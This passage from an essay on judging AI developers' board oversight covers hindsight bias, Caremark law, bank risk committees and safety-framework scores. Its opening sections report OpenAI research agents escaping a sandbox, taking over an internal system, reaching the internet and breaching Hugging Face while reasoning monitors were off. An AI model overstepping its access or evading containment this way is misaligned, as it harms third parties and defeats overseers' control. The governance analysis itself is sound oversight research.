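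OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' internet access, strengthened its sandboxes and, for a time, paused some training. Staff responding to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late June the default was to let activity continue, and the run went on because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

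The sandbox failed, the repairs of early July failed within a day or so, and the monitors of agents' reasoning were not running. To say how close the breach came to something much worse, a precursor analyst would need the probability that the remaining safeguards would also fail, including the chance that the agents would have been willing to do greater harm. Whether they would have been willing was outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that question among those METR thinks a full investigation should answer.

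### When the directors knew, what they asked and what they changed

The events so far are mostly evidence about OpenAI's staff and managers. They become evidence about the board only once we know when the directors learned of them and how they responded. The Safety and Security Committee could have learned of them at several points, and the timing would have affected what it could influence.

| Date | What someone at OpenAI knew | What directors could still have influenced |
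|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet | Whether training continued before anyone closed the gap |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to get into the network | Whether the run continued |
| 5–6 July | Someone had taken control of Artifactory | Whether cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 20 July | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The investigation and the repairs |

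The first public sign of the committee's involvement comes after the last of these dates. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a company statement of 24 July that outside advisers were helping with a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The same wording appears in OpenAI (2026), the company's first notice of the incident, which is dated 21 July but was later updated. The technical report, published in August, describes the committee in one sentence, as providing independent oversight of safety and security practices. It adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established governance processes, but does not give a date when anyone told the committee about the incident.

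If the directors first heard in late July, that is weak evidence about them. Almost any board would hear about a breach that was in the newspapers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose instead that they heard on 5 July and asked whether anyone had seen agents behave this way before. That would be stronger evidence of real oversight, because few ceremonial boards would have asked. To answer, someone would have had to connect the crash with the observations of May and June, and the tests might not have resumed two days later.

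Directors can't ask about an incident nobody mentions to them, and a part-time committee can't fairly be expected to read every alert, but directors can decide in advance what managers must report. An evaluator should therefore also ask what reporting rule was in force on 27 June. If the agents' takeover of an internal system fell below the threshold for telling a director, the evaluator should ask whether the committee chose that threshold or never considered one. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass concerns up to someone with the authority to act, and on who can stop a run or approve its restart. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

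Some of the warnings may have reached people well above the on-call staff. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times investigation based on emails and interviews with unnamed workers. Two employees reportedly warned top executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, and the workers said no new security measures followed. If that account is right, either the executives didn't pass the warnings on to the board, or the directors received them and it made no difference. These possibilities would count against the board to very different degrees, and outsiders can't yet tell which is true.

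The changes OpenAI made afterwards can't settle the matter either. After a public embarrassment on this scale, cautious managers would tighten security whatever their directors did. Suppose 90% of companies with genuine boards would make such changes, and 80% of those with ceremonial boards. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1. Now suppose that after a private warning like the one in May, with no public pressure, 50% of companies with genuine boards would make similar changes, but only 10% of those with ceremonial boards. The ratio is then 5. A private incident is therefore a better test of a board than a famous one, but outsiders seldom learn how the company handled it.

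We would need to know what managers had proposed before the directors saw the plan, and what changed afterwards, to credit the committee with any of the repairs. A director's request to extend monitoring to a test the managers had left out would be some evidence that the committee contributed, while her approval of a finished plan would be very weak evidence.

In its published accounts, OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July, say whether any director knew of the earlier signals by then, or describe any question the committee asked or change it required. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and the company allowed them to publish thirty of these. It would be useful to know whether the directors read that report or a summary written by managers.

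The three dismissed researchers published a letter on 8 October 2026 urging OpenAI to keep working with outside investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, while KJZZ describes the recipient as OpenAI's safety leadership. The company replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Neither outlet reports a reply from the committee.

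This silence is only slight evidence against the directors, because boards seldom publish their deliberations. If 90% of genuine boards and 95% of ceremonial ones would have stayed as quiet as this one, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, which barely lowers the odds that the board is genuine. OpenAI could give much stronger evidence by publishing the date the committee first heard of the agents' message board and the questions its members asked.

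## Why judgments made after the event mislead

Even if OpenAI published that date and those questions, readers would already know that the agents later broke into Hugging Face. That knowledge can distort their view of the directors in two ways. Hindsight bias tends to make people judge an event as more foreseeable once they know it happened. Outcome bias tends to make them rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out.

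Suppose directors approve a release when the evidence supports a 2% chance of a serious incident, and the incident happens. An evaluator with hindsight bias thinks the evidence must have indicated a chance of about 10%. An evaluator with outcome bias may accept the 2% estimate and agree that the risk was reasonable, but still rate the directors lower because the incident happened.

### Experiments on hindsight and outcomes

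*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, but each group read a different ending, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

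In one group of students, those who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than people who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

These students may have learned something from the ending, since a British win could mean the British were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed what people who didn't know the ending had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to judging a board, because an evaluator has to work out how things looked to directors who did not know what was coming.

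The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated its importance at 5.8 if they had read that the British won, 4.3 if they had read no ending and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Anyone who now searches OpenAI's files will notice the agents' messages from May at once, but the staff who saw them that month did not yet know the outcome that makes them stand out.

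In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

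Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so no one could keep two answers consistent. The gap was wider this time, with an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success. Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap is undeserved blame and how much is undeserved credit.

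### From a small bias to a different verdict

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides that described a city's decision about a drawbridge it had built. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter. Ice or a loose boat could get stuck under it and cause a flood that would do $1 million in damage. The operator was therefore worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

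Some students heard witnesses at a planning meeting set before any flood. Others heard witnesses give nearly the same evidence at a trial, set after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery.

| What the students heard | Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting | Should the city hire an operator? | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial after a flood | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
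| The same trial, with a warning about hindsight | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Three quarters of the first group made a choice that most of the other students considered negligent. The groups were small, and part of the difference could come from the trial setting, which may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski doubted that the setting explained the difference, because students in the trial groups also judged the flood more likely.

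A modest hindsight bias can change a verdict because the verdict depends on whether the estimated risk exceeds a cut-off. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a juror would have put the chance of a flood at 6% before it happened. Doubling the odds raises that to about 11%. If the cut-off is just below that, the juror will judge a sensible decision to save money on precautions to be negligent.

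The usual effect of hindsight is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew an outcome and people who didn't. With a difference of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), also found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

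FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The bias is probably real, since many other studies have found it, but its size varies too much to correct a verdict by subtracting a standard amount.

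Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. *Inside the Judicial Mind*, a study of 167 federal magistrate judges, found a significant hindsight effect. The judges were somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of the five errors studied, but hindsight bias was not one of those two.

### How US courts judge directors

Roese and Vohs (2012) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that the law of many countries allows courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. American courts give company directors further protection. Delaware's case law matters most here because OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are most large US companies.

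Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless the plaintiffs overturn that presumption, the judge will not assess whether the decision was wise. This makes the rule an effective defence against outcome bias, because the result has no chance to influence the judge's view of the decision's quality.

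But the rule protects decisions, and a board that never considered a danger hasn't made a decision about it. Delaware's Court of Chancery addressed such boards in its 1996 *Caremark* ruling. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. The court said directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them the information they need.

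Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach this duty. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and weren't merely careless.

For many years shareholders almost never got far with such claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice-cream company, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food-safety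 regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because this did not show that the directors themselves had made any effort to oversee the company's most important risk.

The Court of Chancery reasoned similarly about Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and no routine for discussing it, and managers told directors about safety when they chose to. After the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges take the complaint's allegations as true, and both cases settled before a trial could test them.

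The Caremark standard removes some hindsight. An outbreak doesn't change whether a board's earlier minutes mention food safety, and someone could have checked Blue Bell's in 2014. In Boeing's case, the judge knew of two crashes when she assessed the years before the first. But she needed much less hindsight to criticize how the directors responded to the first crash in the four months before the second, because they already had the first crash as a warning.

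Hindsight still affects which boards are examined, because shareholders sue after a disaster. Other food companies may have had equally empty minutes in 2014, but nobody sued them because nobody fell ill. A ruling can therefore establish that a board neglected its duty without showing that the board was worse than others that had better luck.

A judge must also decide which risk the directors should have been watching. This was easy for a company that made only ice cream. A frontier developer faces several different dangers, and whichever one occurs will afterwards seem to have obviously deserved a committee. Deciding which messages were warnings raises the same difficulty as the officers' reverses in the Gurkha passage. The Court of Chancery recognized this in 2009, when it dismissed shareholders' claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the mortgage crisis, because the supposed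 warnings were mostly public news about a worsening market.

Requiring bad faith for liability makes a judge influenced by hindsight less likely to condemn a careful board, but it also lets more ceremonial boards escape. Suppose that, after a disaster, 99% of genuine boards and 90% of ceremonial ones would avoid liability. Avoiding it then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of genuine oversight, so outsiders should give a board hardly any credit for successfully defending a Caremark case. A ruling against the directors has a ratio of one tenth, which is strong evidence that their oversight was ceremonial.

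### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision. Their students knew everything the physician knew, so the patient's death should not have changed the rating. Outsiders who judge a board rarely know what the directors knew. Baron and Hershey wrote that people who know only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that bad decisions caused a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident.

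Suppose a careless decision to release a model leads to a serious incident 5% of the time, and a careful one 1% of the time. An incident multiplies the odds that the decision behind it was careless by five. If half of all such decisions are careless, that probability rises from 50% to 83%. If only a tenth are careless, it rises from 10% to 36%, so the directors were still probably careful.

Now suppose the evaluator obtains a complete record of what the directors knew, what they asked and why they approved the release. She can then judge the decision directly, so if the incident still affects her rating, she is showing outcome bias.

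Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this argument against other researchers, whose studies they thought had not shown that judging by outcomes is a bias at all. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their case rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Applied to a board, the fallacy would be to reason that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, and so the decision was bad. This reasoning fails as a strict deduction, but it is a sound way to update odds if one also accounts for how common bad decisions were beforehand and how often good ones end badly. The 36% in the example already includes both.

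Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive the people judging them. Directors have such a reason, and their company's staff and lawyers usually write the minutes. So an outsider who can see almost nothing of what a frontier developer's board does may fairly count an incident against it, but should give the incident less weight as more of the record becomes available. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, says that courts decide what to do with outcomes "in a scattershot fashion".

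### When a good result excuses a bad process

The same bias can favour directors. Earlier research, summarized by Lewis and Simmons (2020) in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people judge unwise decisions positively when they turn out well. The spacecraft manager whose mission survived by luck benefited from this. A board that oversees rare catastrophic risks is more likely to be judged too favourably than too harshly, because almost none of its decisions will be followed by a catastrophe.

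David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, addressed this in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, where he was Musk's expert witness on nonprofit governance. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

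Molo supplied the facts, and Schizer's job was to say what they would mean if Molo proved them, so his answer is not evidence that any of this happened. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000. A lawyer for Microsoft suggested in cross-examination that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for.

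Suppose that one model in fifty has a serious danger that a review would catch. If a company skips every review, 49 of its 50 releases will still look fine. Directors who judge by results would object only once, after the harm, and would take the other 49 releases as proof that reviews waste time. If they object the first time a review is skipped, they can prevent the harmful release.

The false statement in Molo's scenario would also be serious because directors rely on managers for their information. A chief executive who misleads colleagues about one review gives the directors reason to doubt what he says about the rest, and their trust is not restored when the model later turns out to be safe.

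A company's rules might have exempted a model from review, perhaps because it differed only slightly from one that staff had already tested. An evaluator would ask whether the exemption was reasonable on the day of the release and when the directors found out about it. Directors who learned of the missing review within days and demanded one acted while the danger was still uncertain. If they learned of it a year later, the year without harm would make it easy for a ceremonial board to let the matter drop.

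### Recording reasons first and hiding the result

Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. In Kamin and Rachlinski's third group, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but these instructions made no significant difference. Earlier researchers had urged people to try harder and paid them for unbiased answers, also without success. Guilbault and colleagues found no less hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce the bias.

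Kamin and Rachlinski noticed that the few experiments that succeeded in reducing hindsight bias had made people do some work, such as writing out reasons why a different outcome could have occurred. Their own students only had to think about how the outcome could have been different. For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which people judged more fairly after considering what the decision-makers had intended.

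A board can make the reconstruction much easier by writing down its reasons before anyone knows the result, because even honest directors may misremember them later. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and understated those for events they believed hadn't.

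For a model release, the directors might record that they saw a 0.1% chance of the model helping someone shut down a hospital within a year, that they relied mainly on two weeks of tests by outside experts, and that they would withdraw the model if anyone got round its safeguards in under a day. Each director should write down her own estimate before hearing the others', or the record will mostly reflect the chair's view. The board should then leave a dated copy with someone outside the company so that nobody can revise it later.

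No one can check the 0.1% estimate against a single year without an attack. But the directors can forecast more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will defeat a safeguard within a month. If they give each of fifty such events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. Judging the directors by these outcomes is fair because luck tends to average out over fifty cases. If thirty happened, the directors were far too optimistic about the safeguards, whether or not any serious harm followed.

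Companies have a reason to resist recording the probability of a catastrophe. A lawyer may well advise directors never to do it, since the figure would look terrible in court if the catastrophe happened. Under Caremark, the same record could help the directors by showing that they had considered the danger. Directors can also copy their numbers from a manager's slide, so an evaluator should check whether the numbers change in response to new evidence.

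The other part of the remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who review the decision. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials so that jurors consider the defendant's conduct before they learn about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only method that removes hindsight bias completely, but they saw enormous practical difficulties. Jurors can guess that there was an accident because the case is in court.

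An AI developer could keep hindsight out of judgments of its board by having every major release reviewed, including those after which nothing went wrong. Reviewers might receive twenty files, each ending on the day the board decided, and rate the oversight in each without knowing which releases led to trouble. This would also reveal reviews that were skipped before release, even when the model happened to be safe. Reviewers would already know the outcome of a widely publicized release, so they would have to rate the oversight within days of the decision, before the outcome is known. If it is too late for that, the company can at least give the file to one panel that knows the outcome and another that doesn't, if it can find one, and treat the difference between their ratings as a rough measure of hindsight.

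Reviewers who don't know the outcome can rate only what is in the file, so if managers left out a warning, the reviewers may approve a decision they should have condemned. Once they have put a rating in writing, they should therefore learn the outcome and look for anything the file should have contained. If they then change the rating, they should have to name the missing document that led them to change it.

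## Committees, policies and reports that can exist without oversight

A board can have a committee charter, a safety policy and minutes of every meeting even if its supervision has never affected a decision. Charters, policies and counts of meetings are process indicators, meaning observable features of how oversight is done. Outsiders rely on them because companies publish them and anyone can count them. They are weaker evidence of oversight the more often boards that oversee in name only have them too.

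### How form comes apart from practice

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because other people expect a respectable organisation to have them. An organisation without them looks careless and may lose money or staff. But following every official procedure can get in the way of the work, so managers often keep the procedures on paper but work as they did before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders tend to assume good faith and don't look closely.

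AI developers have faced an expectation of this kind since 2024, when a group of them promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count 12 companies that have published frameworks and six that promised to but have not. A company has a good reason to publish a framework and avoid being counted among the six, whether or not its directors intend to use it.

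The usual remedy is an audit. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't judge the work itself, such as how well a hospital treats its patients. Instead, they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring quality and whether its records show that staff followed it. Organisations then learn to produce records that are easy to check.

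In its May 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that staff ran a required test on time and that the right executive signed the result, but would not have to ask whether the test could have detected the danger or whether a bad result would have changed anyone's mind. Such a review is still worth having because it would catch skipped tests.

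### The same committee on paper and in the room

Researchers know most about audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 42 audit committee members at US public companies about six areas of their work. The interviews showed both substantive monitoring and ceremonial action in all six. Many of the directors tried to monitor effectively and to avoid joining committees that were only for show. Their answers varied with their accounting expertise and whether they had joined before or after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for audit committees.

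Directors have a reason to describe themselves as diligent, so their reports of ceremonial conduct are probably more reliable than their reports of substantive conduct. Because they reported both kinds, judging a committee by one meeting can mislead. Directors who question a cyber test closely may approve a report on biological weapons without discussion because none of them understands it.

A later survey, *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), contrasts substantive, extensive and proactive conduct with ceremonial, limited and reactive conduct. Members with internal auditing experience tended to do more extensive oversight. Certified public accountants tended to do less, even though that qualification looks ideal in a director's biography. The analysis was exploratory, and accountants may do less because they need less time.

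At an AI developer, the contrast might look like this (the examples are invented):

| What an outsider can see | Ceremonial use | Genuine use |
|---|---|---|
| The committee meets every quarter | Managers present slides for 55 minutes and directors approve them in five | Directors read the report a week earlier and spend the hour on questions |
| The company has a safety policy with a risk threshold | A model crosses the threshold, managers propose a higher one, and directors approve it | Directors ask what managers have learned that makes the old threshold wrong |
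| Managers send directors a report on each major model | Directors note the report | Directors send it back because engineers stopped testing after two days |
| An internal auditor reviews safety tests | The auditor checks that each form has a signature | The auditor repeats some of the tests and tells directors where the results differ |

A company could write in its annual report that either kind of committee "met four times and reviewed the company's safety practices". Brennan and Kirwan (2015) complain in *Audit Committees* that researchers have mostly studied what audit committees should do, or tried to link their structure to results, and have paid too little attention to what members actually do.

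They also describe how the UK's Financial Reporting Council tried to get more informative reports. The council urged committees to say what they had done, and not just what they do. Some of the good practice it highlighted was a matter of wording, such as writing "examined" instead of "reviewed". A ceremonial committee can make that change as easily as a genuine one. Falsely claiming that the committee had sent back a particular cyber test in March would be riskier, because the engineers who ran the test would know.

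### Risk committees at banks

Banks offer the best data, because they have had risk committees for years and their share prices give a daily measure of risk. Two studies of US banks seem to disagree. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* examined controls that banks had mostly chosen for themselves, while *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), examined controls required by law.

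| | Controls that banks chose | Controls that the law imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | 94 banks, 2005–2015 |
| What differed | The strength of the bank's risk management, on a six-part index | Whether the bank had to add a risk committee (14 banks) or a chief risk officer (4 banks) |
| Comparison | Banks with a weaker index, and the same bank in other years | Large banks that already had a committee (38) or an officer (19) |
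| Main measure of risk | Average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of days | Volatility of daily share returns |
| Result | Risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation on the index | No effect from a committee; higher risk after adding an officer, but not once 2008 and 2009 are left out |

Four parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's index cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer (the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank), whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

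On its worst days, the average bank's shares fell 4.7%. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index would have lost between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a natural experiment. The act and the rules under it required public banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them. If a committee lowers risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add one than at those that already had one.

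Daily volatility did not fall more at banks that had to add a committee. It fell from 2.6% to 1.7% at those banks and from 2.9% to 1.6% at banks that already had one, though the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it and again found no effect.

The two results can be partly reconciled if cautious bankers both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers, because the officers would then be associated with low risk without causing it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the years that followed, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

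Ellul and Yerramilli tried to remove the influence of a bank's general caution by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's index from what other banks of similar size had done after 1998, since those choices should not reflect the bank's own caution. The index's link with lower risk held in both tests, but they accept that a causal effect is hard to separate from the influence of general caution. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about banks that choose a committee freely.

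Choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Hines and Peters (2015), who studied financial institutions that formed risk committees voluntarily and concluded that the committees' effect was largely symbolic.

The two studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli used definitions so broad that every bank had a board committee for risk throughout the period and a chief risk officer by 2008. The differences they found in later years therefore came from the officer's rank and pay, the directors' experience and the number of meetings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether it had a risk committee, and whether that committee was separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met at least once a quarter. The law also required committee members to understand risk management, but the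 researchers could not judge this objectively from company filings. A strong risk function could well make a bank safer even if ordering the bank to form a committee does not strengthen its risk function.

Finally, "no causal effect" here means that the researchers did not detect one, and 14 banks are too few to rule out a useful effect. On Ellul and Yerramilli's preferred measure of risk, the published figures imply a 95% range of roughly 8% lower to 24% higher after a bank adds a committee. The lower end of Ellul and Yerramilli's estimates, 5.4%, lies inside that range, although the comparison is loose because adding a committee is not the same as moving up one standard deviation on their index. The banks that already had committees were also hit harder in 2008 and 2009, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards.

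A regulator deciding whether to require safety committees at AI developers needs to know whether committees make companies safer. An outsider judging one board needs to know only whether having a committee is a sign of a careful company. It is one if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to form committees, even if the members do nothing useful. But it stops being a sign once a regulator makes every company form one.

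Both studies measured bad days on the stock market, which every bank has every year. A bank's directors can see those losses and learn from them. An AI developer's directors cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened, so even a proven effect at banks might not apply to AI developers.

### Grading what AI developers write

No one has a daily measure of catastrophic risk at AI developers, so researchers have graded documents. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

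For each criterion, a framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company that "will" do something scored higher than one that "may consider" it. One researcher scored the first three areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, 90% each on whether a board committee oversees risk. Anthropic received 25%, and the other nine companies received 10% or less.

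OpenAI earned its score with a passage saying that its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and that the board can reverse a decision where necessary. The committee's formal powers are among the strongest at any developer. Naver earned the same score by writing that its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they based these scores only on what companies had written. They did not examine internal practice, and they gave companies credit for committing to a process regardless of its quality. OpenAI would have received 90% whether its committee had reviewed every decision that year or none.

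A framework can have one good passage and still give the directors who make the final decision little to base it on. Naver's framework, for example, scored 7% for analysing risks and 0% for describing the security measures that would stop someone stealing a model.

Anthropic's 25% may also mislead, by understating its oversight. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of its policy, which said that the board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models, but did not name a risk committee. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee of two directors. The company also scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It had the highest governance score overall, at 49% to OpenAI's 35%, though an evaluator who looked only at board committees would rank OpenAI higher.

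Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. G42 came third overall. Even if they did not favour G42, a company that knows what graders look for can supply it.

### What happens when outsiders reward a sign

Suppose that 90% of genuine boards have a safety committee and only 30% of ceremonial boards do. Having a committee then gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the board being genuine. An observer who gave a board a 25% chance of being genuine should raise that to 50% when she learns that the board has a committee.

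Now suppose that investors, journalists and graders start to praise companies for having committees. Ceremonial boards notice and form them, until 85% have one. The likelihood ratio falls to

0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06

and the same observer should now move only from 25% to about 26%. The committees at genuine boards are as good as they ever were, but she can no longer use them to tell those boards from the others.

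Anyone who only counts committees will draw the wrong conclusion from this change. If a quarter of boards are genuine throughout, the share of all boards with a committee rises from 45% to about 86%. A journalist could report that safety oversight had nearly doubled, although no more boards were genuine than before.

Similarly, 40% of banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition. From then on, simply having a risk officer did not distinguish one bank from another. Banks still differed in the officer's standing, since only 43.5% of them had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives in 2009.

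Banks can also write more about risk without overseeing it better. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their filings to shareholders and found that the average count nearly doubled between 2005 and 2015. They could not tell whether banks were paying more attention to risk or trying to reassure shareholders. The count rose both at banks that the law had forced to add a committee and at banks that already had one, and the increases did not differ significantly.

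A company can raise its framework score in the same way. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. They reasonably present this as evidence that better commitments are feasible. But a company's lawyers could also raise its score substantially by copying paragraphs from competitors, without changing how anyone makes a decision.

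Companies with less at stake may find it easier to promise more in writing. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered to be at the frontier. They suggest that frontier developers could learn from these companies, or that these companies can write ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Rewarding boards for having a committee can still do some good. A few boards that form one for show may appoint a stubborn director who takes the job seriously. If enough do, the share of boards with genuine oversight rises, and an observer should start with a higher prior probability that any given board's oversight is genuine. But she should not treat the committee itself as stronger evidence about a particular board, since most ceremonial boards have one too.

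### What keeps a sign informative

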